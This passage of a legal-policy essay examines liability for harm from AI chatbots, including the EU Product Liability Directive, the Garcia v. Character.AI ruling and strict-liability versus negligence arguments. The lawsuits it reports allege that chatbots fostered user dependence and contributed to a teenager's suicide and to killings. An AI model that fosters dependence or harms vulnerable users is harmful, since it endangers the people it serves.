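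A delay in transposing the directive can hurt claimants, because EU law does not generally let one private party enforce an untransposed directive against another. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Someone who still loses out may be able to sue the state, but that is a slow way to get compensation.

### What American courts have decided

The best-known American ruling on chatbot harm concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway decided which of her claims could proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the order does not establish that the app caused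 the boy's death.

Conway allowed product liability claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). This distinction resembles the EU's between software and information, and is just as hard to apply to a fault the system has learned. A chatbot's tendency to encourage dependence is a feature of the software, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes.

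The companies also argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims. Conway was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the model's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so the defence could still matter later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025), she dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let several others continue, including one for wrongful death.

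Two details of the case could matter to systems that learn from users. Character.AI's users can create and share characters, which might allow the company to blame a character's creator. Garcia alleged that these characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The judge also found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google was liable as a component maker, based on her allegations that it had contributed technology and helped to integrate it. If later courts agree, a company that supplies a base model could still be liable even if another company trained the model on users' chats.

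Other cases have decided less. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. He ruled on whether the federal case could run alongside similar state cases, not on whether OpenAI was liable. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the parents in Raine argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

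None of these rulings decides whether a developer is liable when a chatbot causes harm through behaviour it learned from its users. The South Korean judgment on Lee Luda does not decide this either, because it compensated people for the use of their messages, not for what the bot said. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like Garcia's may give claimants "false hope" about how such litigation will end.

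### Should a careful developer have to pay?

Scholars disagree about whether a developer who took every reasonable precaution should pay for harm that nobody foresaw. The economist Steven Shavell made a classic argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence law encourages people to take care when they do risky things, but gives them little reason to do those things less often, because a careful person does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

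Suppose a company takes all reasonable care when it retrains its chatbot on users' feedback, and each retraining earns it $15,000 and causes an expected $20,000 of harm. Under negligence, the company doesn't pay for the harm, so it keeps the $15,000 and will retrain as often as it can. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm and loses an average of $5,000 each time, so it will retrain less or look for a safer method. A court could in theory reach the same result by calling frequent retraining careless, but courts more often examine how a company did something than whether it did it too often.

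David Vladeck argued for strict liability on different grounds in *Machines without Principals* (2014), which is mainly about driverless cars. He argued that when a machine causes an accident and nobody can find the fault behind it, the injured person should not bear the loss, which the manufacturer can spread over all its customers through the price. This works well for a learning chatbot too, since paying a few cents more for a subscription is easier than paying a year of medical bills. Strict liability also avoids what Matthias called the responsibility gap, because a company can owe compensation without deserving blame.

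Supporters of fault-based liability reply that a developer cannot guard against a danger nobody has imagined. Strict liability can still lead the developer to do less of a risky activity, but this may be harmful if the activity is useful. The company in the earlier example loses $5,000 each time it retrains. If each round also gives users $30,000 worth of better answers that the company cannot charge for, society gains a net $25,000 per round, yet strict liability gives the company a reason to stop.

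Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that when a machine is safer than the person it replaces, its mistakes should be judged by the standard of negligence, so that the law does not discourage people from adopting it. This is persuasive for a system that reads medical scans, because its errors can be compared with a doctor's. It is less helpful for a companion chatbot, which has no agreed human equivalent and may cause harm by being available all night to someone who would otherwise have called a friend.

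Negligence and strict product liability are more alike in practice than their names suggest. Many American courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, much as the Hand formula does for negligence. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, whether a product is defective depends on the safety people may expect and the uses that were foreseeable, and developers are excused for defects that nobody could have discovered. The directive's clearest advantages for someone hurt by a learned fault are that hostile users do not reduce the developer's liability, that the developer must often disclose its evidence, and that the developer cannot defend itself by showing that the fault appeared after release.

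The main disagreement over unforeseeable behaviour is about the development risk defence. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that the defence should not apply to makers of emerging digital technologies. The directive kept it, so the injured person bears the loss unless a country has chosen otherwise. The defence protects developers from paying for dangers no one could have known about, but it also weakens their incentive to investigate what their systems might learn, because new knowledge of a danger can end the defence.

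The European Commission also proposed a directive in 2022 to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to bring AI liability rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Kokalari's reply is incomplete, because the AI Act lets authorities fine a company but does not give an injured person a right to damages. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Socialist Brando Benifei about another difficulty, how to divide responsibility among the several companies behind one AI system. If the Product Liability Directive does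 not cover someone's loss, they have to rely on national law, which often means proving that the developer was careless.
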